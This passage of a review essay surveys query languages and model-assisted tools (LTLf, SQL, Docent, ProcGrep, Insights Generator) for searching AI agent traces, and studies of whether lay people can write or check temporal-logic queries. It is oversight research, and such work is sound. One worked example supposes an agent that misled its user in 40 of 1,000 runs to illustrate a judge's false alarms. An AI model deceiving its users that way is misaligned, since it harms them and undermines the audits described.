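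| Condition | ASQ-IT's style of menu | LTLf | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is Claude-4 | Only with a special predicate | Only with a special predicate | Yes |
| The run is from the past two weeks | Only with a special predicate | Only with a special predicate | Yes |
| The project is in Python | Only with a special predicate | Only with a special predicate | Yes |
| The task's difficulty score is above 3 | Only with a special predicate | Only with a special predicate | Yes |
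| A search comes before three or more file reads, all in the first 8 steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least one edit comes after those reads | Not together with the row above | Yes | Yes |
| No test comes before the final submission | Only within a clip, which may start after a test | Yes | Yes |

With "first-8" as a predicate that is true at steps 1 to 8, the last three rows become this LTLf formula:

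F(search ∧ XF(read ∧ XF(read ∧ XF(read ∧ first-8 ∧ XF edit)))) ∧ (¬test U (submit ∧ ¬XF submit))

"XF" means "at some later moment", so the nested brackets require a search, three reads and an edit in that order. The part after "until" identifies the final submission by requiring that no other submission follows it. Without the "first-8" predicate, one could list every way to place the search and the reads among the first eight steps, but there are 70.

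SQL expresses the count more simply than LTLf. The query looks for a search with at least three reads after it and no later than step 8. To ask for ten reads within the first 20 steps, the user would change two numbers in the SQL query, while the LTLf formula would need seven more nested brackets. AgentLTL avoids some of this nesting because it can also state conditions about the number of calls. DQL can state the first four conditions if the metadata include the right labels, but it has no table with a row for each call.

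Writing the formula also exposes choices that the English request leaves open. "Followed by three reads" could mean immediately afterwards or with other actions in between, and the eight-step limit could apply to the search alone. The formula above allows other actions in between and applies the limit to everything up to the third read. Someone who meant something else can see the difference if they can read the formula.

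### An exact search of inexact labels

An exact query still depends on the labels it searches. ProcGrep derives part of its vocabulary from the traces themselves using byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to split text into tokens. It starts with basic actions, merges the most common pair of neighbouring actions into a new unit, and repeats the process. In the invented run "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit", the most common pair is "edit, test", which occurs twice, so the run becomes "search, read, edit+test, edit+test, submit". Further merges can produce longer units, which represent sequences of actions that recur across many runs.

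Oderinwale had to decide when to stop merging and used the V-measure, a score for how well a grouping matches known labels:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Here h is high when each group contains only one kind of item, and c is high when all items of one kind are in the same group. The known labels were the names of the agents that produced the runs. The score peaked at 0.644 with a vocabulary of 192 units, so Oderinwale stopped there. This is a sensible choice for telling agents apart, but it doesn't ensure that a person would recognise the units as meaningful steps.

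Even the basic labels can mislead. Claude-4 solved 59 per cent of its tasks, the most of the nine agents in one comparison, yet ProcGrep found an edit followed by a test within five steps in 0 per cent of Claude-4's runs. Claude-4 may not have tested its edits. But Oderinwale also reports that the newer Claude models spent much of their time in the shell, a command line where an agent can run almost anything, including tests, so some of Claude-4's tests may have had a different label.

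Oderinwale gave the same search queries to ProcGrep and to six model judges, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of returned results that are correct with the share of correct results returned. The test used ProcGrep's own matches as the correct answers, so ProcGrep was certain to get a perfect score of 1.000. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.278.

The judges' low scores show that they often disagreed with ProcGrep, but not which answers were right. A judge might have misread the trace, understood "followed by" differently, or recognised a test that ProcGrep's labels had missed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.152, below the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini at 0.221, which is odd if the scores measure skill at reading traces. A fair comparison would need people to decide which runs match each query.

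ProcGrep took 1.1 microseconds per decision and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 1.71 seconds, a difference that doesn't depend on whose answers count as correct. At those speeds, 10,000 decisions made one after another would take ProcGrep about a hundredth of a second and Sonnet nearly five hours. ProcGrep also gives the same answer each time, so another person can repeat a search and check the result.

### When one agent starts others

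Programmers have designed query languages for traces since at least the 1980s. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel review four of them and observe that all treat a trace as a more or less flat collection of events, although a program's run has the shape of a tree. A function can call several others, which can call more, and each step happens inside one of these calls. A programmer may want to see what one function printed, but only for the times when a particular other function called it. That is hard, and sometimes impossible, to work out from a flat log.

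Agents that start other agents, like the one in the machine-learning project described earlier, also produce trees. Elkoussy and Perez define a trace as a single sequence of tool calls, and ProcGrep searches sequences of actions. Suppose a lead agent starts sub-agents A and B. A searches, then B searches and cites a source. If we combine their actions into one list, every search has a later citation, so G(search → F cite) holds even though A never cited anything.

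If the record identifies which agent made each call, an AgentLTL quantifier could apply the rule to each agent separately and catch A's omission. That would be too strict if the lead agent were allowed to cite a source that A had found. The rule would then have to accept a citation from the agent that searched or from any agent above it in the tree, so the language would need a way to express which agent started which. When sub-agents work at the same time and the record has no reliable times, as in the Hugging Face transcripts, nobody can be sure how to merge their actions into one list.

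Docent's tables record some hierarchy, since each group of transcripts can have a parent group. A query can go up one level by joining the table to itself, and can repeat the join for each further level. Transluce's list of supported features doesn't mention recursive queries, which would follow the links from group to parent to any depth.

Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel suggest a query language for trees, like the ones web designers use to pick out parts of a page. Users could build queries by dragging blocks together, and advanced users could edit the underlying text. So far this is a proposal with a mock-up of the interface. It excludes programs that do several things at once, so it would not cover sub-agents working in parallel.

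### Who can use these languages

No published study appears to have tested DQL, ProcGrep or AgentLTL on non-experts. Transluce's documentation for DQL reports no user study. Oderinwale writes for developers and compares ProcGrep only with language models. In Elkoussy and Perez's test of seven models, a program generated the rules from correct runs, so the results don't show whether a person could have written them.

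The evidence for richer languages therefore mostly concerns what they can express. They can express requests that ASQ-IT's menus cannot, and a specialist can use them to search thousands of traces exactly. A nurse who wants to know whether an agent always checked for drug interactions before recommending a prescription would still need the specialist to write the query, and would have to trust that it matched her question. Even Docent's users now usually have a coding agent write the DQL, according to Transluce, though they can then inspect or edit it.

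## The case for asking in ordinary language

A nurse who wants to know whether an agent checked for drug interactions before recommending a prescription can already ask that in English. On this view, she should do so and leave the formal work to a language model. She wouldn't have to learn a notation or wait for a designer to add the right menu. ASQ-IT gave up on free text because a program that only matches formulas could not handle vague requests, but a language model can at least attempt them.

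How much she hands over can vary a great deal:

| What she delegates | What the model does | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Writes a formula, such as F recommend → (¬recommend U check) | An ordinary program that tests the formula on every trace |
| Reading | Reads each transcript and decides whether the agent checked properly | The model's judgement |
| Investigation | Decides which questions to ask, given only a broad one such as "Is this agent safe with prescriptions?" | The model's choice of questions, and its judgement |

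The formula in the table means that the agent never recommends a prescription before it has made the check. With translation, mistakes can come only from the formula or the predicates, and anyone who knows LTLf can inspect both. The more the user delegates beyond translation, the vaguer her question can be, and the harder the answer is to check.

### Translating questions into a fixed grammar

The best-known test of translation with non-experts involved a classifier rather than an agent. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers typed questions about a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, such as patients likely or unlikely to have diabetes. A language model translates each question into a small formal language with operations such as "filter",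 "change", "count" and "predict". For example, a user might ask how the predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The translated query selects those patients, adds 10 to their body mass index and runs the classifier again. A program runs the query and puts the results into ready-made sentences.

While the language model writes, the software sets the probability of any ungrammatical continuation to zero, so the result is always a valid query, as it would be with menus, but it can still be the wrong one. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had online workers reword them. The models were small by today's standards, and the best one produced exactly the right translation for 63.5 to 76.8 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from its training examples, the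 figure fell to between 24.1 and 51.2 per cent.

The user study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, five with each tool.

| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Trained group, dashboard | Trained group, TalkToModel |
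|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79 per cent of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard, if unanswered questions are counted as failures. Their median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

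This is a large benefit for people very like the nurse, but the researchers wrote the questions. A participant who was asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient could type nearly the same words into the system. The study therefore shows that ordinary language helps people find an answer, but it is less informative about whether they can form a clear question of their own. Part of the gap is also due to the dashboard's design, since nearly half of the healthcare workers' errors with it were on two questions that took several steps to answer. TalkToModel's grammar also has no "before", "next" or "until", because a classifier judges one case at a time.

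### From classifiers to agents

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The agent controls two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right levels. A language model sorts each question into one of five types and calls the matching tool. One tool estimates which measurements most influenced an action, another shows which rewards the agent expected and when, and the other three simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

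Those simulations can handle words that no menu of predicates would cover. If an engineer asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the system picks a number α between 0 and 1 and smooths the agent's actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, if the pump was running at 2 volts and the agent chose 4, the smoothed action would be 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 volts. The system runs the simulator with the smoothed actions and plots the water levels next to the original ones. For a request such as "why not use a simple on-off controller?", one model writes the controller's code, a second checks that the code does what the user asked, and a third helps repair it if it doesn't.

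Kim and colleagues tested the sorting step on 90 questions they had generated themselves. GPT-4.1, given a few examples, chose the right type 97.5 per cent of the time, and the smallest model they tried managed 88.7 per cent. But choosing among five tools is much easier than writing a formula, and no users took part. TalkToAgent explains particular decisions and doesn't search a record. It can therefore answer some of the "why" and "what if" questions that temporal logic handles badly, but it can't find every time the agent did something.

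### How well models turn English into temporal logic

To search a record by the order of its events, a question in ordinary language has to be translated into something like LTLf. The published tests mostly use LTL, an older version with the same operators but for endless traces. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had language models reword the English. They then asked five models to recover the formulas. They accepted answers written differently from the original formula, provided they were true of exactly the same traces.

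With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69.0 per cent right, GPT-5.5 66.8 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.7 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and their temporal operators more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence had much less effect. Random formulas can have up to nine levels of nesting and be far stranger than anything a person would ask, so these figures probably understate how well the models would do with a driving instructor's questions.

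More natural requests are difficult in another way, though, because the model must work out which of the available predicates the words refer to, as well as how the conditions fit together. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract placeholders with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 48.4 per cent of the time. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion about earlier systems, which translated the logic accurately but struggled to connect it to a concrete setting. For a driving agent, the model would have to match "tailgating" to a predicate like "behind", which may not mean what the user supposes.

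A formula can look correct without meaning what the user intended. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a purpose-built translator that produced grammatical formulas 93.7 per cent of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8 per cent of the time. General models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on the same test.

Results are better for requirements with a clear structure, in which one event triggers another. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models translated most of a small set of requirements nearly perfectly but failed repeatedly on a few. They often reversed the "if … then" in one requirement, and in another, about who may talk and who may only listen during a call, they often left out one of the two groups.

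A reversed "if … then" is easy to overlook because both versions contain the same words. G(braking → behind) means that the agent brakes only when another car is ahead, whereas G(behind → braking) means that it brakes the whole time another car is ahead. A careful driver would satisfy the first formula but violate the second.

### A request with two meanings

Even a perfect translator needs a question with one meaning. One participant in the ASQ-IT pilots wrote, "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." The sentence is unclear about how long the frog waits and why. There may be no log within reach, or there may be one that the frog fails to use.

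Stating the difference in LTLf takes some care. As Amitai and colleagues describe the game, the frog hops up, down, left or right at every step, so it can't stand still. Here, "waiting" means that the frog is on the near bank of the river and hops in any direction except up. "Log-above" means that a log is directly in front of the frog, and "boards" means that it hops up from the bank when a log is in front.

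| Interpretation | Formula |
|---|---|
| It waits while no log is in reach | (waiting ∧ ¬log-above) ∧ X((waiting ∧ ¬log-above) U boards) |
| It waits although a log is in reach | (waiting ∧ log-above) ∧ X(waiting U boards) |

Two short invented runs separate them:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | No log; hops left | No log; hops right | Log; hops up |
| Run B | Log; hops left | Log; hops right | Log; hops up |

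Run A matches only the formula for waiting with no log in reach, and the frog sensibly takes the first log that arrives. Run B matches only the other formula, and the frog waits in front of a log it could have used. The published list of requests doesn't show whether the participant was describing good behaviour or a problem. If it was a problem, a model that used the first formula would return clips of sensible waiting, and the user might conclude that her worry was unfounded.

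A language model could easily write either formula. What it lacks is a reason to prefer one, and the sentence doesn't supply it.

### Letting a model read the traces

Some questions are hard to translate into a formal query because no predicate exists for them. Whether a software agent "gave up too early", for example, depends on what it had tried and what was left to try. A model judge can assess this from the transcript without anyone first defining the phrase.

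Language models can also be used to explain the behaviour of agents that aren't language models. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model explain an agent's behaviour from a compact summary of its observed states and actions. They reported that the explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. But a helpful explanation can still be false, and a fluent one may encourage people to rely on it too much.

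Docent combines judgement with exact queries. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a plan as a series of steps. DQL steps query the database, and Reading steps send the results to a language model. The user describes what she wants to a coding agent, which writes the plan as a short program. One of the worked examples looks for common mistakes:

| Step | Type | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
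| 1 | DQL | Selects 100 transcripts | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | Summarises any mistakes in each transcript in a sentence or two | 100 |
| 3 | DQL | Collects the 100 summaries into one row | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | Sorts the summaries into five to ten categories | 1 |

The number of rows in a DQL result determines the number of model calls, so the only purpose of step 3 is to give the model all the summaries at once. If the user changes a later step, Docent reuses the stored results of the earlier ones.

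A plan like this is easier to check than a single long answer from a chatbot. The interface shows each query and prompt alongside its results, and a user can click from a row to the transcript behind it. She can approve each Reading step before it runs, if she chooses. The prompts are in plain English, so she can judge whether "any mistakes the agent made" matches what she wanted to know.

She is less able to judge the DQL steps, which run without approval by default. Step 1 is titled "Sample 100 transcripts", but its query sorts the transcripts by their identifiers and takes the first 100. That is a fair sample if the identifiers are random, but if they follow the order of the runs, the plan examines only the oldest ones, and someone who couldn't read the query would not learn this from the title. According to Transluce, the interface is also read-only, so to correct the step she would have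 to describe the problem to the coding agent.

Steps in which a model reads transcripts fail in other ways. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two traces will probably report a difference, even when there is no valid one. Its documentation therefore advises against asking whether one model spends less time exploring files than another. It is better for users to have the judge assess the time spent exploring in each transcript separately, then compare the results on a chart themselves. Users should also ask only what the transcripts can answer, because models are more likely to invent an answer when the evidence is missing.

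A judge's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent misled its user in 40 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches 36 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 960. It then flags 36 + 48 = 84 runs. The person asking would see a rate of 8.4 per cent instead of the true 4 per cent, and more than half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. They could discover this by reading a dozen of the flagged runs.

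### Letting a model decide what to ask

Someone who has never seen an agent work may not know what to look for. *Insights Generator*, from the data company Scale AI, describes a system that starts from a broad question, such as why an agent fails, and works out the narrower ones itself. "Scouts" read a small sample of traces and propose hypotheses. A coordinating model picks the most promising and gives each to an "Investigator", which tests it on every trace. The Investigator uses a language model to extract the relevant feature from each trace, then uses ordinary statistics to compare groups, such as successful and failed runs. It judges the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with a count and the traces that support it.

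In one example, an agent answering expert-level academic questions used Python and got the answer wrong in 112 runs. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. A search for error messages would have missed those 94 runs.

People often read five transcripts, notice something striking in two of them and assume it is typical. Testing on all the traces guards against this mistake. However exact a count like "94 of 112" looks, it is still only as accurate as the model's labels.

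In the most relevant part of the evaluation, professional software engineers who build language-model agents received reports and had a fixed time to improve the program around an agent's model (its prompts, tools and control logic). They did not know which system had written their report. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote the comparison reports with several sub-agents.

| Test | Engineers per group | Success rate before changes | With the comparison report | With the *Insights Generator* report |
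|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The spreadsheet result is statistically significant (p = 0.016) and the other narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.053). No group of engineers worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 27 to 57 per cent came from the report. In a separate test on the spreadsheet tasks, a coding agent made the changes, starting from a success rate of 41 to 44 per cent. It reached 84 per cent with reports from *Insights Generator* and 78 per cent with no report or traces, which suggests that much of the engineers' improvement could have happened without a report. All the engineers in a group received the same report, so the engineers' study compares one report with another.

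Twelve experts rated the individual findings from two reports on the spreadsheet tasks and gave the systems almost the same score, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The comparison system scored slightly higher on correctness, but the difference was not significant and the raters agreed with one another very little. Language models acting as judges showed a much clearer preference for whole reports from *Insights Generator*, which won 76 per cent of comparisons on average over two benchmarks, against 61 per cent for the runner-up.

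An analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average for those two benchmarks, and cost about $174 a round on the longest traces. That may be less than the cost of a week of an engineer's time. But everyone who used these reports could open the agent's code and see whether a suggested fix worked, which a nurse given the same report could not do.

### When the user cannot read the query

The main objection to translation is that a user who cannot read the query cannot tell when it is wrong. Suppose the model translates the nurse's question as F recommend → F check, which means that if the agent ever recommends a prescription, it also checks for interactions at some point. The formula accepts every run in which the agent checked only after recommending the drug, which is what she was worried about. The program reports no violations, and she sees no sign of the error.

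Studies of database queries show that this problem persists even when people can read the query. For *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Half wrote their queries by hand, and the other half asked in English and received SQL from a system based on GPT-4o. Those who asked in English took 31 per cent less time per query but got 46 per cent of the answers right, compared with 64 per cent for those who wrote by hand. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most wrong answers came from queries that ran and returned plausible tables, and participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict whether they were right. The tasks also came with hints naming the relevant columns, which the nurse would not have.

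People also differ in how much of a task they want to hand over to a model. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people faulty model-written queries to repair. Eight were students with less than a year of SQL experience. Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks with ChatGPT and 5 of 16 with only a search engine, though finished tasks were not necessarily solved correctly. The researchers had found that the models could already make this kind of repair, so participants could often have asked for a complete solution. Yet nearly three-quarters of their prompts asked for help with understanding or with one limited part of the task. Some participants deliberately withheld information so that the model could not take over.

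Supporters of translation have three replies to the objection, and each gives the user something other than the formula to inspect.

One way to catch mistakes is to turn the query back into English. In the robot system of Bayat and colleagues, fixed rules convert the formula into a sentence, and the user has to confirm it before the robot acts. Using rules is a sensible precaution, because when the same researchers had language models reword such sentences for their benchmark, they corrected 29.3 per cent of the rewordings by hand. For the nurse's faulty formula, a rule-based version might read, "If the agent eventually recommends, then it eventually checks." A careful reader would notice that this doesn't require the check to come first. A smoother paraphrase, such as "the agent checks for interactions when it recommends a drug", would hide the error. But a literal rendering of a long formula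 can be nearly as hard to follow as the formula itself, and the researchers have not yet tested how well users catch mistakes this way.

Another reply is to show examples. A user can tell from matching clips that a query is too broad, but only if she watches enough of them. If a fifth of the results are wrong and she watches four chosen at random, she has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of seeing no wrong ones. She can't tell from matching clips that a query is too narrow, because the missing clips never appear. To notice that, she needs to see near misses, which are runs that almost satisfy the query but fail one condition. She could settle the frog question in seconds by pointing to whichever of runs A and B she meant.

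Database researchers have tried something similar with a tool called DIY, which splits a query into steps and shows the result of each on a small sample of data. Users can edit the sample to see what changes. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, participants in an exploratory study checked queries this way, though some struggled with the explanations of how tables were joined.

The system can also ask a question such as "Was there a log within reach while the frog waited?", which would resolve the request at once if the model detects the ambiguity. Such questions have a poor record in practice. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared a dialogue system with step-by-step explanations, diagrams and plain editing of the SQL. The 26 participants came from a university campus, and nine were novices who did not know SQL's syntax. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that none of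 the aids significantly improved accuracy or speed over plain editing. Participants liked the dialogue least because it often introduced new errors. The non-experts found the step-by-step explanations more useful than the experts did. The systems compared predate today's language models, which may generate better questions.

Combining these aids has produced more encouraging results. SQLucid explains each part of a query in plain language, highlights the matching words in the user's question, and lets the user edit the explanation directly. In a study with 30 participants, again as Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise it, people completed 85 per cent of tasks accurately with SQLucid, compared with 67 per cent for DIY and 56 per cent for a dialogue system. The gap between novices and experts also narrowed. Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, to 6.4 out of 7, but they still got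 about one task in seven wrong.

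## Can non-experts write and check queries about time?

Menus, formal languages and translation by a model all require a user who can tell whether a query means what she intended. She might recognise the right query in a list, write it herself, or work out what a given formula permits. A person can have one of these skills without the others, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on different people and in different notations.

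### Choosing the right query from a list

The main evidence about lay people comes from a test of ASQ-IT's driving menus. Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded two who had finished unusually fast. Training took about ten minutes and covered the highway, the idea of an AI agent and the menus. Each part ended with a quiz that participants had to pass before going on, and they could then try the system for as long as they liked. The test had two questions of each of these types:

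| Participants saw | They chose |
|---|---|
| A video | The query that could have produced it |
| A description in words | The matching query |
| A query | The matching description |

Every question had four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of participants chose correctly. They also did better than chance on the other two, but with 38 people, a success rate of about 40 per cent would have been enough to show that.

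Two confusions accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the wrong answers. Some participants mixed up whether the agent was behind another car or in front of it. Others misunderstood the condition on the middle of the clip, most often by ignoring it. In one published question, the start and end of all four queries fitted the video, so participants had to check the middle condition to find the answer.

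Only the middle condition in the form concerns what happens between the first and last moments. Someone who ignores it can still describe the first and last frames of a video, but has not learnt to ask about the order of events. The easier questions used fewer middle conditions, so the 90 per cent figure may partly reflect answers that people could work out from the start and end alone.

Amitai and colleagues conclude that lay people can formulate queries, but participants in this study did not have to compose one. Composing a query means filling in a blank form with 30,000 possible combinations, without a list of options to suggest which menus matter. Participants had ASQ-IT open during the test. It turns queries into videos, so it could not answer the questions directly, but a patient participant could have run the four candidate queries and compared the clips.

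The graduate students who used ASQ-IT to look for a fault wrote their own queries, and one of them made a mistake that a multiple-choice test would not reveal. This student filled in the form correctly but treated the query as a command to the agent instead of a search. After watching clips that began in lane 3, the student set lane 1 as the end, hoping to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that satisfy the query, so a failure to reach lane 1 would never appear.

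### Writing a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learnt LTL, the version of temporal logic for endless traces. Over two years and four rounds, participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English:

| Round | Participants | Wrong, English to logic | Wrong, logic to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 students on a university logic course, who wrote questions and answered one another's | Not comparable | Not comparable |
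| 2 | 57 students in the next year's course | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students from a later year, who thought aloud as they worked | 47% | 24% |

Formal methods uses logic to specify and verify systems, so most of the researchers in round 3 worked on subjects close to LTL. The other participants were students who had all been taught some LTL, so the study did not test people without training in logic. Even after four lectures on temporal logic, a lab session and two assignments, the students in round 2 got nearly half of their formulas wrong. Lay people would probably do worse, which supports the decision to hide formulas from ASQ-IT's users.

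For the later rounds, the researchers picked questions that had produced revealing mistakes in round 1, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of everyday requests. Participants in round 2 could check whether a formula was grammatical, but the instructions did not allow them to test what it meant.

The same people did much better at judging whether a trace matched a formula. The errors the researchers classified made up about 12 per cent of these answers in round 2, 3 per cent in round 3 and 14 per cent in round 4. One likely reason is that someone checking a trace has every condition in front of her, whereas to write the formula she has to notice the conditions that an English sentence leaves unsaid.

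### The missing "always" and the misread "until"

The condition that people most often left out was "always". In ordinary English, "if the car brakes, there is a car ahead" sounds like a rule for the whole drive. In temporal logic, braking → behind applies only to the first moment. This invented run shows the difference:

| Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| lane-1 | lane-1, braking | lane-1, behind, braking |

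The formula G(braking → behind), where G means "always", fails because the car brakes on an empty road at moment 2. Without the G, the formula applies only to moment 1, when the car isn't braking, so it holds. In every round, each question that asked for a formula got at least one answer that left out an "always".

"Until" caused more trouble in reading. Half of the students in round 2 and nine of the eleven in round 4 treated "x until y" as if y might never happen. A less common mistake was to think that x has to stop when y begins. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk connected with training to reduce such errors, show this reading next to the correct one. Two more invented runs separate the three interpretations of behind U lane-2:

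| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Correct reading | If lane 2 is optional | If "behind" must end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | behind | behind | behind | No match | Match | No match |
| Run B | behind | behind | behind, lane-2 | Match | Match | No match |

Using English words for the operators does not prevent such mistakes, and can cause new ones. In round 2, students wrote formulas in a notation that used "after" for "next", so "after Red" meant that the red light was on at the next moment. Some students used the word to join two events, as in English. The software silently inserted an "and" between neighbouring terms, so it accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state", and the board responsible for Alloy, the modelling language the notation was based on, agreed to restrict the automatic "and".

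### Recordings that end

Agents' recordings are finite, which creates further opportunities for error. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested LTLf on two classes of students in the UK and on researchers, most of whom had attended a symposium on logics of this kind. They also tested ordinary LTL on a class in the United States, once before its lecture on the subject and again afterwards. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

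| Group | Number of respondents | Matching traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium researchers | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students, before the lecture | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US students, after it | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The US class also had harder questions after the lecture than before it, so its small improvement probably understates what the students learnt. Even so, every group found writing harder than reading, and reading harder than matching. The US students were the closest to beginners. Before the lecture they had only a textbook to read, and they got two-thirds of their formulas wrong.

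The new mistakes in LTLf often concerned the length of a trace. For example, ¬X blue is true if the blue light is off at the next moment, but also if there is no next moment, because X blue is then false. Four answers gave only the first case.

A harder example, in driving terms, is G(braking → X(¬braking ∧ X braking)). On an endless trace, a car can satisfy this formula by braking at every other moment. A recording that includes any braking cannot satisfy it, because each time the car brakes it must brake again two moments later, and the recording eventually ends. A search with this formula would therefore return only runs in which the car never brakes. Seven answers to the equivalent question about a red light failed to recognise this problem. One, for instance, said that the trace needed at least three moments.

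### Judging what a formula permits

A person responsible for an agent may want to know whether a set of rules would keep it safe, which is a different task from finding an example of its behaviour. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on this task using signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include numerical measurements and time limits. The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. After adjusting some overstated self-ratings, the researchers counted 13 participants as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar.

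The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification, which is a formula that every plan for the blue team had to satisfy. They chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
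- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans satisfy it and still lose.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

The participants were biased towards accepting specifications. Most of their answers were right when a specification was valid, but wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped as soon as they had found one winning plan. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace-matching answers from the 2022 LTL study and found that people similarly had more trouble when a trace did not satisfy the formula.

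Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but format had no significant effect on their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty, though it doesn't prove that the formats are equally good. It also casts doubt on the idea that users could check a model's translation by reading an English version of the formula.

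Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its rank correlation with score was 0.28), but it did not help people notice their own errors. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a supervisor could not have relied on either group's confidence to decide which answers to check.

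Siu and colleagues report that such experiments are rare. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. An earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested how well students on a formal specification course understood Z, another specification language. The students were again better at recognising the notation than at working out its consequences. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, they interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

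### One matching clip or every possible plan

Lay people chose the right ASQ-IT query about 90 per cent of the time on most questions, while participants in the capture-the-flag study scored 45 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from the logical form of the tasks. An ASQ-IT search only has to find one clip in the recording that satisfies the formula, whereas participants validating a formula had to judge whether every plan that satisfies it also wins, including plans that nobody has thought of.

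Suppose the blue team has one player, who starts at home, and the specification is F flag ∧ F home. There are no red agents in this invented game:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Satisfies the specification | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | home | flag | home | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | home | flag | flag | Yes | No |

The player starts at home, so "eventually home" is already true. The specification therefore permits a player to reach the flag and never bring it back. The correct formula is F(flag ∧ F home), which requires the player to be home after reaching the flag. Someone who considers only plan A will call the faulty specification valid.

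In validation, the user has to think of plan B herself. If she used the same formula to search a recording that contained a run like plan B, the computer could show her that run. She would see a player standing at the flag and realise that something was missing from the query.

Other differences also contributed to the gap. The capture-the-flag formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and nested conditions, while ASQ-IT's users saw a short form. The participants, the training and the number of answer options differed too. To show how much of the gap comes from the change from "some" to "every", an experiment would need to give the same lay people both tasks.

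### Which mistakes a user can see

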